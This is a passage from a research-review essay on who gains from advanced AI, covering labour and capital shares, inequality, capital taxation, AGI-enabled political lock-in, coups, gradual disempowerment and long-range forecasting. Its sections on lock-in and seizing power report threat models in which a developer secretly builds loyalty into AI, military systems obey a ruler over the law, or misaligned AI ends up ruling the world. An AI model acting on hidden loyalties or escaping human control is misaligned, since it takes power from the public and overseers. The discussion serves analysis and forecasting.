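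Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner. He thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value in a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. Capital would then have to earn at least 33% a year before depreciation, no matter how much capital already existed.

That is a high return for an office building but perhaps not for a robot that can build robots. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) describes an economy in which each robot can build A robots a year. If owners assign a fraction s of the robots to building and a fraction δ wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of s × A − δ a year. With A = 1, half the robots building and 30% wearing out, the stock grows by 20% a year. But if a robot needs five years to build another, A is 0.2, and at the same rate of wear the stock shrinks even if every robot is building.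 The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly machines could reproduce themselves, including the mines and power stations they need, and nobody has observed an economy in which machines do this.

Land, energy or minerals could also run short. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for roughly 5% of world income today. They expect that share to stay low for a long time, although it could eventually approach 100%. A shortage of land would slow the accumulation of robots, as Albrecht says, but landowners would gain from it, and people with only their labour to sell would gain little.

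### Work that people want other people to do

Even if machines could perform any task, some customers would still want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas explores this possibility. He notes that before industrialisation people knew the weaver who made their shirts and the baker who made their bread, and that the maker's skill and reputation were part of what they bought. Human work might survive automation if buyers valued that connection again.

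Trammell takes the objection seriously and shows that even a weak taste for human work could be enough. His example gives a person's satisfaction as

u = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is now machine-made goods and L is human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But when someone already has plenty of machine-made goods, another is worth almost nothing to her. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to buyers.

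| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In this example, machines eventually become so abundant that nearly all income goes back to labour. Even so, Trammell expects the labour share to fall in the long run.

One reason is that buyers have limited time. A concert by human musicians takes an evening, and if machines offered something much better, many people would turn down the concert even if it were free. Besides labour, beaches and historical artefacts would also stay scarce because their supply can't grow, and governments may always want more weapons than their rivals have.

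Trammell's main argument is that new products keep arriving. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend almost everything on songs. But other people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although nobody has copied it exactly. Trammell expects intelligent machines to invent goods faster than people tire of the existing ones. He also cites a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that the US labour share has fallen as firms found new uses for capital.

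These are analogies, and Trammell grants that the taste for human work may be stronger than they suggest. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers that play better. But arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector less than 0.6%, so such work would have to expand enormously to support a whole population. It might also make a few stars rich and leave everyone else with little. Trammell points out that the labour share could then stay well above zero while typical wages became a tiny part of the economy.

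Full automation would not necessarily lower wages. In the simplest models they rise, because people can still trade with the owners of machines, though Trammell thinks they could also fall to zero. The technology analyst Ben Thompson follows Trammell and Patel's logic in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* but doubts that the outcome would be a problem.

### From a high capital share to runaway inequality

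Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

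They expect it to rise because different people own different kinds of capital. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their homes, and ordinary houses don't help build robots. Company shares are likely to gain much more value, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

A Gini coefficient of 0.95 might still be stable if everyone saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return, faced the same tax rate and suffered no losses. But, as Piketty argued, the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. They can pay for better advice and invest in private companies that are closed to most people. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. The richest 1% of American families now own 32.5% of household wealth. If these families' wealth grew 1%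 a year faster than everyone else's, they would own about 57% after a century, and if it grew 3% a year faster, they would own about 90%.

Past fortunes usually didn't last, because heirs spent them and entrepreneurs overtook them. Trammell and Patel think entrepreneurs will stop disrupting old fortunes when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns. A family that spent its capital could then never earn it back by working. The persistence of wealth across generations, which is well below 1 in studies of families, would rise to 1 or more for families that keep saving.

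Wider share ownership could delay the divergence in wealth, but even equal shares would not stop it. If everyone began with equal wealth, the richest 1% would start with 1% of it. If their wealth then grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, they would take almost 400 years to get back to 32.5%. With an advantage of 3%, they would take about 130. Trammell and Patel also want to reduce the difference in returns directly, by making it easier for small savers to pool their money and for young companies to sell shares to the public. They accept that AI might do some of this on its own, if it made private firms easier to value.

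Competition may reduce the returns themselves. In Project Syndicate in 2015, the economist Brad DeLong summarised Rognlie's view that concentrated capital partly corrects itself because accumulation makes the rate of profit fall, to which DeLong's own response was "perhaps". Trammell and Patel accept that most of the gains from a new technology usually go to people other than its developers, as the railways enriched the merchants who used them more than the engineers who built them. Competition could therefore prevent a few AI companies from taking everything, but it wouldn't necessarily restore labour's share of income. If robots made everything and competition drove prices down to costs, those costs would still be payments to the owners of robots, land and energy.

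### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to underused labour. A poor country can import existing machines and methods, which quickly make its workers more productive. South Korea and Taiwan are the best-known examples.

The production function shows why investors can earn more by moving capital to where labour is plentiful. If σ is 0.5 and a poor country has a tenth as much capital per worker as a rich one, with the same technology, each unit of capital earns about six times as much in the poor country. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, capital earns the same in both countries, and investors have no reason to prefer the poor one. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021), whom Trammell and Patel cite, conclude that this force for catch-up growth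 would end. To a first approximation, a country that started with a twentieth of the rich world's capital per person would keep about a twentieth of its income per person.

Robot factories could still move to poor countries, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, but the profits would go to the factories' owners, who might live elsewhere. Natural resources could partly help poor countries attract investment and earn income. American companies, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf states for their oil rather than their labour. But even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only 5% of world income from them, which is not enough to close the gap with rich countries. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

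This forecast is about relative incomes. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian technology company Infosys, told an AI summit in February 2026 that the aim should be to help a billion people learn better and to widen access to health care, according to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). AI could do that even if India never caught up with the United States in income. But cheap AI services would not solve every problem, because a country that sells little the world wants would have trouble paying for imports.

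### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think that if capital concentrates without limit, the main remedy is the one Piketty proposed, a steeply progressive tax on capital. The tax would have to be global, because new investment could quickly move to wherever taxes were lowest. They believe redistribution would be feasible as long as democracy lasted.

Albrecht replies that the tax could hurt the workers it is supposed to help. Savers who want 3% a year after tax will stop investing if they get less. The capital stock then shrinks until the pre-tax return is high enough to give them 3% after tax, which leaves workers with less capital to work with.

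In the earlier example, capital stopped growing at four times its starting level. If the government takes 25% of the return after depreciation, savers need 4% before tax to keep 3%, so they stop investing when the return before depreciation falls to 9% instead of 8%. The economy ends up with 36% less capital, and wages are 10% lower. Workers lose the equivalent of 8.9% of national income at the start, while the tax raises 7.1%. They would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

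Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital slows growth, and that it would slow growth more in an automated economy than it does now, but they would still tax it to limit inequality. If labour's share of income were already close to zero, workers would have little in wages left to lose. Albrecht worries more about the decades before then, when wages still matter, and his objection is strong for that period.

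The objection is weaker if rich people keep saving regardless of the return. In his later essay, Trammell suggests that wealth will pass to people who compete for status by owning more productive capital than their rivals. Such people might accept a low return, in which case the tax would fall mainly on them. In an added note, Trammell and Patel acknowledge that an alternative, a flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally, would redistribute income without discouraging saving. But capital would still become concentrated, so the tax would do little about the power that comes with owning it.

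### The case for continuity

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will follow older patterns. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They contrast this with the view of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

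Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about diffusion, the process by which people and organisations learn to use a technology. Companies first have to turn new capabilities into products, then individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Better models speed up only some of these steps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they would expect the effects to be slow even if capabilities kept improving rapidly. They cite air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks.

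Narayanan gave a newer version in 2026, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He divides most cognitive work into three roughly equal layers: deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. AI now writes most code, he says, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. If AI reduced execution time to zero and nothing else changed, an engineer could finish three projects in the time two used to take, and further improvements in code-writing would not increase that output.

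This explains well why AI that writes code hasn't eliminated programmers, but it doesn't show that deciding and delivering will always need people. Narayanan's interviewer, Yascha Mounk, suggested that companies designed around AI might automate those layers too, and Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement. Trammell and Patel would also expect demand for labour to stay high while any layer depends on it, so a few years of employment figures for one occupation are consistent with both accounts.

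Dario Amodei, the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the speed of adoption. Outlook India reports that he said in February 2026 that AI could have a much greater economic effect even if its capabilities stopped improving, because companies are slow to adopt it. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are now old. They wrote in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models' release, but such a figure can change quickly when a company changes its product.

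The economist Diane Coyle adds that growth depends on what people want as well as what technology can produce. Writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, she notes that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Growth in Anthropic's most extreme scenario would be comparable to the pace that took China from poverty to advanced technology in 25 years.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the historical record will remain useful for decades. Capital would still need workers, so accumulating more of it would tend to raise wages, and poor countries could keep catching up. Governments could respond with familiar policies such as retraining. But we can't infer from slow diffusion whether a break will eventually come. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to forecast beyond the world they describe, and compare the attempt to predicting computers at the start of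 the Industrial Revolution. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for the full automation of work is just after 2100. One could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for 2050 and Trammell and Patel's for 2150.

### How completely machines must replace labour

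The two accounts disagree about whether there will still be an important bottleneck that only people can relieve. Even if the remaining human tasks earn little at first, they could later earn a large share of income. Suppose machines account for 99% of income and people, who do the few remaining human tasks, account for 1%. If machine output grows a hundredfold while human output stays fixed, people's share rises to about 50% when human and machine work are complements (with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5), but falls to about 0.1% when they are substitutes (with σ at 2).

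The number of jobs left for people is therefore a poor guide to their share of income. Trammell and Patel's argument can hold even if some human jobs remain, as long as each has a machine-made alternative that buyers would switch to when the human version becomes expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, extended to the long run, depends on at least one essential kind of work, such as taking responsibility for decisions, having no such alternative. They think many limits on AI should come from outside the technology, so they are partly recommending that societies keep people in these roles.

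Albrecht can make weaker assumptions than either. In his middle scenario, machines replace labour easily but imperfectly, capital stops accumulating, and the capital share settles at perhaps 50%, 60% or 70%. Wages would still be a large part of the economy, though the pattern of the past two centuries would have changed. Even a 50% labour share would do little for most people if machines could replace every worker except a few thousand performers.

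## Whether political control could become permanent

Governments can tax or seize wealth, so whether the owners of AI stay rich depends partly on who governs and for how long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could allow a regime to last for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Such a regime would be an example of lock-in, in which some feature of society, such as who rules, becomes stable for a very long time. No government has lasted nearly that long, but that is reassuring only if whatever ended past governments would also end one that had AGI.

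### Why rulers have lost power

Some regimes change because their leaders die. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every god but Aten and gave monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both claims could be true, because most dictators lose power before old age would have killed them, but when one does die in office, the successor may take the regime in a new direction.

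MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can desert him. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI systems wouldn't have this problem. He would also have little to fear from strikes, for the reasons in Garfinkel's argument about automation and democracy.

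Foreign rivals ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. They can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. AI would remove the check that foreign rivals provide only if one state or alliance came to dominate all the others.

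Mistakes and new technologies have brought down rulers too. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects both to matter less eventually. He argues that AI advisers would help leaders anticipate problems, and that technology will stop destabilizing governments once people have invented everything important. Until then, rapid progress would bring more surprises than leaders face today.

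The number of these checks that AI removes matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each year a dictator has a 3% chance of dying, a 5% chance of losing power to his own supporters, and a 1% chance each of losing it to a popular revolt and to foreigners. His expected time in power is one divided by the total yearly risk.

| Checks that still work | Yearly risk | Expected time in power |
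|---|---|---|
| All four | 10% | 10 years |
| All except death | 7% | 14 years |
| Revolt and foreigners | 2% | 50 years |
| Foreigners only | 1% | 100 years |

Sandberg estimates that eliminating natural death would add only four years to a dictator's rule, because the other dangers remain. Even a dictator with an immortal body and a perfectly loyal army would last about a century on average if foreigners had a 1% chance of removing him each year. Lock-in over millions of years requires each of these risks to fall almost to zero.

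### How AI could preserve a regime

MacAskill describes how a government that already dominated the world might make its control permanent. It would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and build police and military robots that obey the constitution and report any attempt to build rivals. It would store copies of the AGI in many places. The AI systems that do the daily work might change their aims as they learned, so the government would regularly reload the original AGI to check on them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the American constitution.

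Digital storage makes accurate copying fairly easy. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong. If a computer compares the copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that destroys a data centre destroys every copy in it, so the government would have to spread the copies around the world.

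It is harder to make sure that AI systems keep applying the constitution as its founders intended, because new situations will come up in which the old rules have no clear meaning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest presenting the facts in different ways to several fresh copies of the original AGI and letting them discuss the answer. A very cautious regime could also ban any line of thought that might change its values, even if that meant stopping philosophy or technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues regard their arguments about storing values and defending a dominant regime as solid. They are less sure that AI systems would never drift from their goals, because they can't show that they have found every possible cause.

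Finnveden and colleagues' argument assumes that people can make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which is an unsolved problem. A regime that already dominated the world would face an easier version, since human-level systems would be enough and no competitor would be rushing it. If people build powerful AI without solving this problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics would not return.

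Very long lives could have a similar effect. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Less drastically, people might choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their own children. A dictator could then do without surveillance, because he would know that nobody wanted to rebel. Democracies could keep their values fixed in the same way, if each generation made sure that the next one agreed with it.

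Space settlement might preserve a distribution of power without any dictator. Political scientists call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the distances between stars could make that advantage permanent. If each star system went to whoever arrived first, the groups most powerful at the start of settlement could keep nearly everything, as could the richest bidders if governments auctioned the systems. He estimates that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, so the decision about who gets them could come soon after AGI. This is very speculative, since nobody knows how war between star systems would work.

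### Why feasible does not mean likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible. Their strongest claim is that a regime could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. That condition is demanding, and they accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution that its own founders could never change.

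They do offer one general reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one at some point. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the probability is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. But the conclusion depends on the chance staying fixed. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the probability would never rise above about 18%.

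MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects. He cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks rapid AI progress would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, and that its leaders would want to protect their position during a dangerous period. Their control could become permanent without a plan for it, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain another forty.

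The idea explains how lock-in could start without anybody intending it, but lock-in lasts only if every extension succeeds. If each extension doubles the time a government is secure and has a 90% chance of success, a government that starts with ten secure years has about a 48% chance of completing the seven doublings needed to pass a thousand years. Permanence requires the chance of failure to shrink with each extension, which MacAskill expects as technology improves and rivals disappear.

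Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to AGI by 2100, an 80% chance that AGI makes lock-in feasible, a 30% chance that one group then comes to dominate the world, and a 50% chance that this group entrenches itself. Multiplying these gives about an 11% chance of lock-in. Only the first number comes from a published forecast, and the others are her own. Replacing the 30% with 15% or 60% would be just as easy to defend, and would change the result to about 5% or 22%.

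MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The estimate is his judgement rather than the output of a model, and it leaves about two-thirds of the variance for later generations to settle.

### Seizing power and losing influence

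Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours problem profile describes how a small group could deliberately use AI to take power. Large undertakings currently need many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Somebody with a large AI workforce could do as much without persuading anyone. If armies come to rely on AI, a head of state might have military systems that obey him instead of the law, a developer might secretly build in loyalty to itself, or attackers might hack the systems.

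Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. That record is good evidence about coups that need human soldiers, but weaker evidence about coups that don't. A successful coup would also give the plotters control of only one country, so it might be just one step towards permanent control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over governments and markets without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that people influence these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but that institutions also serve people because they need workers. A shop sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them can pay because they have jobs. A government wants healthy and educated citizens partly because they pay taxes. If AI did the work and taxes on AI companies paid for the state, these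 incentives would weaken even if elections continued.

Competition would keep pushing firms to replace people with AI, because a firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms with faster and cheaper AI ones. The winners could spend their profits on persuading politicians and the public to remove the remaining obstacles to replacing people, which would increase their profits further. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, through investments or government payments, but have less and less say in how the economy is run. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so people can no longer afford necessities.

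Oil states offer a partial test of the argument about taxes. Saudi Arabia and Qatar live largely on oil and gas, and their citizens can't vote their rulers out. But Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is one. So money that doesn't come from citizens' work doesn't destroy an established democracy automatically. (All three countries still need people to run them, so none shows what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.)

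The two routes lead to different forecasts about today's elite. A successful coup would leave a few people in charge, perhaps some who already run governments or AI companies. In the extreme version of gradual disempowerment, the owners lose control too, because they hand over decisions they can no longer follow. Who holds power now would then be a poor guide to who holds it later, even though most people would have lost their influence permanently.

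### Whether rivals and open models would keep power spread out

The simplest reason to doubt lock-in is that many actors hold power and want to keep it. Hadshar includes this point in her list of counterarguments, and the similar capabilities of current AI models support it. In May 2026 Epoch AI scored the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta between 155 and 159 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. No company had a decisive lead among released models. But all four companies are American, so a US government that took control of them would face no comparable rival at home. The best Chinese model scored about 152.

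A lead of this size matters little if everyone grows at a steady rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to show how accelerating growth could change that. In the model, two economies follow the same path, but one is a period ahead. If output grows as e^t, the leader is always 2.7 times as large as the follower. If growth speeds up, so that output follows e^(t²), the leader is 20 times as large in period 1 and nearly 150 times as large in period 2. The follower is still only one period behind, but by then it may be too weak to resist.

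Outgrowing every other country would still take time. A country that started with a quarter of world output and grew 1% a year relative to all the others would need more than 570 years to reach 99%. At 10% a year it would need about 60 years, and at 30% about 22. Rivals could use those decades to copy its technology or form an alliance against it. They might also attack while they still could, which MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise as a danger when one power pulls away from another.

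Rivalry between states does more to protect people from a world government than from their own governments. Two countries could keep each other in check for centuries while each made its own regime permanent. Rivalry also speeds up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because governments and firms that keep slower human decision-makers fall behind their competitors.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another way for AI to spread. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model of the time had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its previous study. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching. In newer results listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open models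 lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September.

The real lag may be longer than four months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which would make the lag nearly eight months. Epoch AI also can't count models that companies haven't released. Still, a lag of under a year means that nobody has so far been the only one with a given level of released AI capability for long.

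This evidence comes from a period when AI research still depended heavily on people. If the leader automates its research and starts to progress ten times as fast, a four-month lead would contain 40 months of progress at the old pace, and a seven-month lead almost six years. If the followers also sped up tenfold, they would close a four-month gap in about 12 days. Which of these would happen depends on whether followers can automate their research at about the same time, and we can't infer that from the present lag.

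Having the same model also doesn't give everyone the same power. Five companies own most of the world's computing capacity, so a leader could run millions of copies of a model while someone who downloads it could run only a few. Companies also release open models by choice, and they might stop or governments might make them stop. Epoch AI lists an October 2026 report in which an open model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. As this kind of capability spreads, the case for surveillance and central control will look stronger.

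### Whether institutions would adapt in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

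Jedlička shows that resistance is missing from the scenarios, which is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Most people would lose from it, including many who are powerful now, and Hadshar thinks ordinary regulation might be enough to share the gains and prevent misuse. People who want power may also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would be strong enough to change the outcome. He also expects serious social conflict, which could end with power in fewer hands.

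Kulveit and colleagues reply that automation weakens the tools of resistance, including strikes. Protesters will also find it harder to organise if companies and governments can use AI to influence what they believe. If both sides are right, the outcome depends on timing, because opposition has its best chance while people still do most of the work.

A very fast technological transition would leave voters and governments little time to respond. If a century's worth of new technology arrived in a decade, a country that held elections every four years would go through forty years' worth of change between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same speed-up to the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

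Other counterarguments on Hadshar's list are about whether concentrated power would be bad. A single AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and a single world power would have no rival to go to war with. AI might also make most people richer than today's richest, if their rulers allowed it. Hadshar finds these points plausible but not very convincing. They also don't count against lock-in, because the high living standards they describe would last only as long as the people in control wanted them to.

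### What a small chance of lock-in does to a forecast

Lock-in changes how much of today's advantage we should expect to last. Suppose a ruling group passes on three-quarters of its advantage to each 30-year generation, so r in the persistence formula is 0.75. When AGI arrives, there is some chance that lock-in preserves whatever advantage is left. Otherwise, the advantage keeps fading at the same rate. The table gives the expected share of today's advantage that remains after 600 years.

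| Chance of lock-in | AGI in 30 years | AGI in 120 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 15% | 6.6% |

If AGI is 30 years away, a 5% chance of lock-in raises the expected surviving share to 4.1%, about 13 times what it would be with no chance of lock-in. Even for a forecaster who is 95% sure that power will keep changing hands, over 90% of that estimate comes from the case in which lock-in happens.

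Whether political control becomes permanent depends on how power is distributed at the transition to AGI. Today's distribution is useful mainly as a guide to that one, and it is a much better guide if AGI is 30 years away than if it is 120. At the transition, a large fortune might matter much less than control of the best AI systems, the chips or an army, and a law passed in the next decade could change who controls those.

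The possibility of lock-in doesn't help with a forecast for 2050, because most advantages will not have had time to fade by then even without it. For the far future, it makes evidence about the next few decades more valuable, including evidence from historical trends. Lock-in would preserve whatever is in place when it happens, which could be a broad distribution of power. Finnveden and colleagues note that liberal democracy may itself need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, whose 1787 constitution has preserved some of their values for over two centuries. If the United States reaches AGI first and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the constitution could help to govern the far future.

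## Whether evidence can settle the disagreement

Estimates of how likely lock-in is depend heavily on guesses, and it may take a century or more to see which forecasters are right. Until then, they can check how accurate long-range forecasts have been and look for observations that would change their minds.

### How well experts have forecast the next 25 years

Most forecasting research covers periods of months or a few years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that ran for up to 25 years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, and the last ones came due in 2022.

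The questions were about things that change slowly. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a topic if it had been a large part of their careers or they had written about it. The 1988 group had four nuclear experts, and the 1997 group had eleven, along with nine experts on borders.

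They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Topic and period | Experts | Non-experts | Always predicting no change |
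|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts were better than the non-experts at distinguishing the countries that would become declared nuclear powers from those that wouldn't. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise didn't help with forecasting border changes. The experts gave changes that happened an average chance of 37%, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%.

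Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the science of building a bomb is much better understood than the politics of moving a border. They suggest that a few questions may be enough to predict what a nuclear expert will say: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions or aid could stop it. In 1997, one expert singled out South Asia and North Korea because the expert thought sanctions could not overcome nationalism there, and put North Korea five to ten years from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

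The nuclear experts were also better at adding up risk over time. If a country without the bomb has a 20% chance of getting it in each five-year period, the chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters raised their estimates too little for longer periods, but the nuclear experts came closest to the correct arithmetic.

This is encouraging, but only three countries became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' advantage depends on very few events. A nuclear war could also have erased that advantage. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average 5% chance of a nuclear war within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%, so the experts would have scored worse on that question if a war had broken out. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing topics to give long-range forecasters a fair chance.

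Forecasts about who gains from AI seem to involve both kinds of question. How quickly robots could build more robots is partly an engineering problem, so experts may have useful knowledge about it. Whether governments will tax the robots' owners looks more like the questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years and found that, soon after the fifty-year mark, the border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%. Three points are a thin basis for such a long extrapolation, but the result is a poor sign for political forecasts about 2100.

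### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Past forecasts could provide evidence sooner, since their results are already in. Luke Muehlhauser searched for them on behalf of a grant-maker but could learn little, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Many old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet may qualify, but if it means billions, they were wrong by decades. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers later found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted people from age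 15.

Even when we can tell whether forecasts came true, the forecasters usually didn't say how confident they were. Getting half of their predictions right is a fine record if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a terrible one if they gave each 90%. We also need to know how hard the questions were, since predicting in 2026 that the world will have more than five billion people in 2036 takes no skill. Most old studies don't compare forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the trend.

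Many forecasts about AI lack a date and a probability. Hinton's prediction that AI will make most people poorer has neither, nor does Solon and Gramm's prediction of prosperity. Garfinkel's estimates include both. He gives a 70% chance that the average country will be more democratic in 2050, as measured by Polity, and somebody will be able to score that forecast. His estimate for a thousand years from now is just as precise, but nobody alive today will find out whether it was right.

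### Eight weeks of looking for a crux

People who disagree about the distant future can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change their view of the larger one, and choose one that will be answered soon. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

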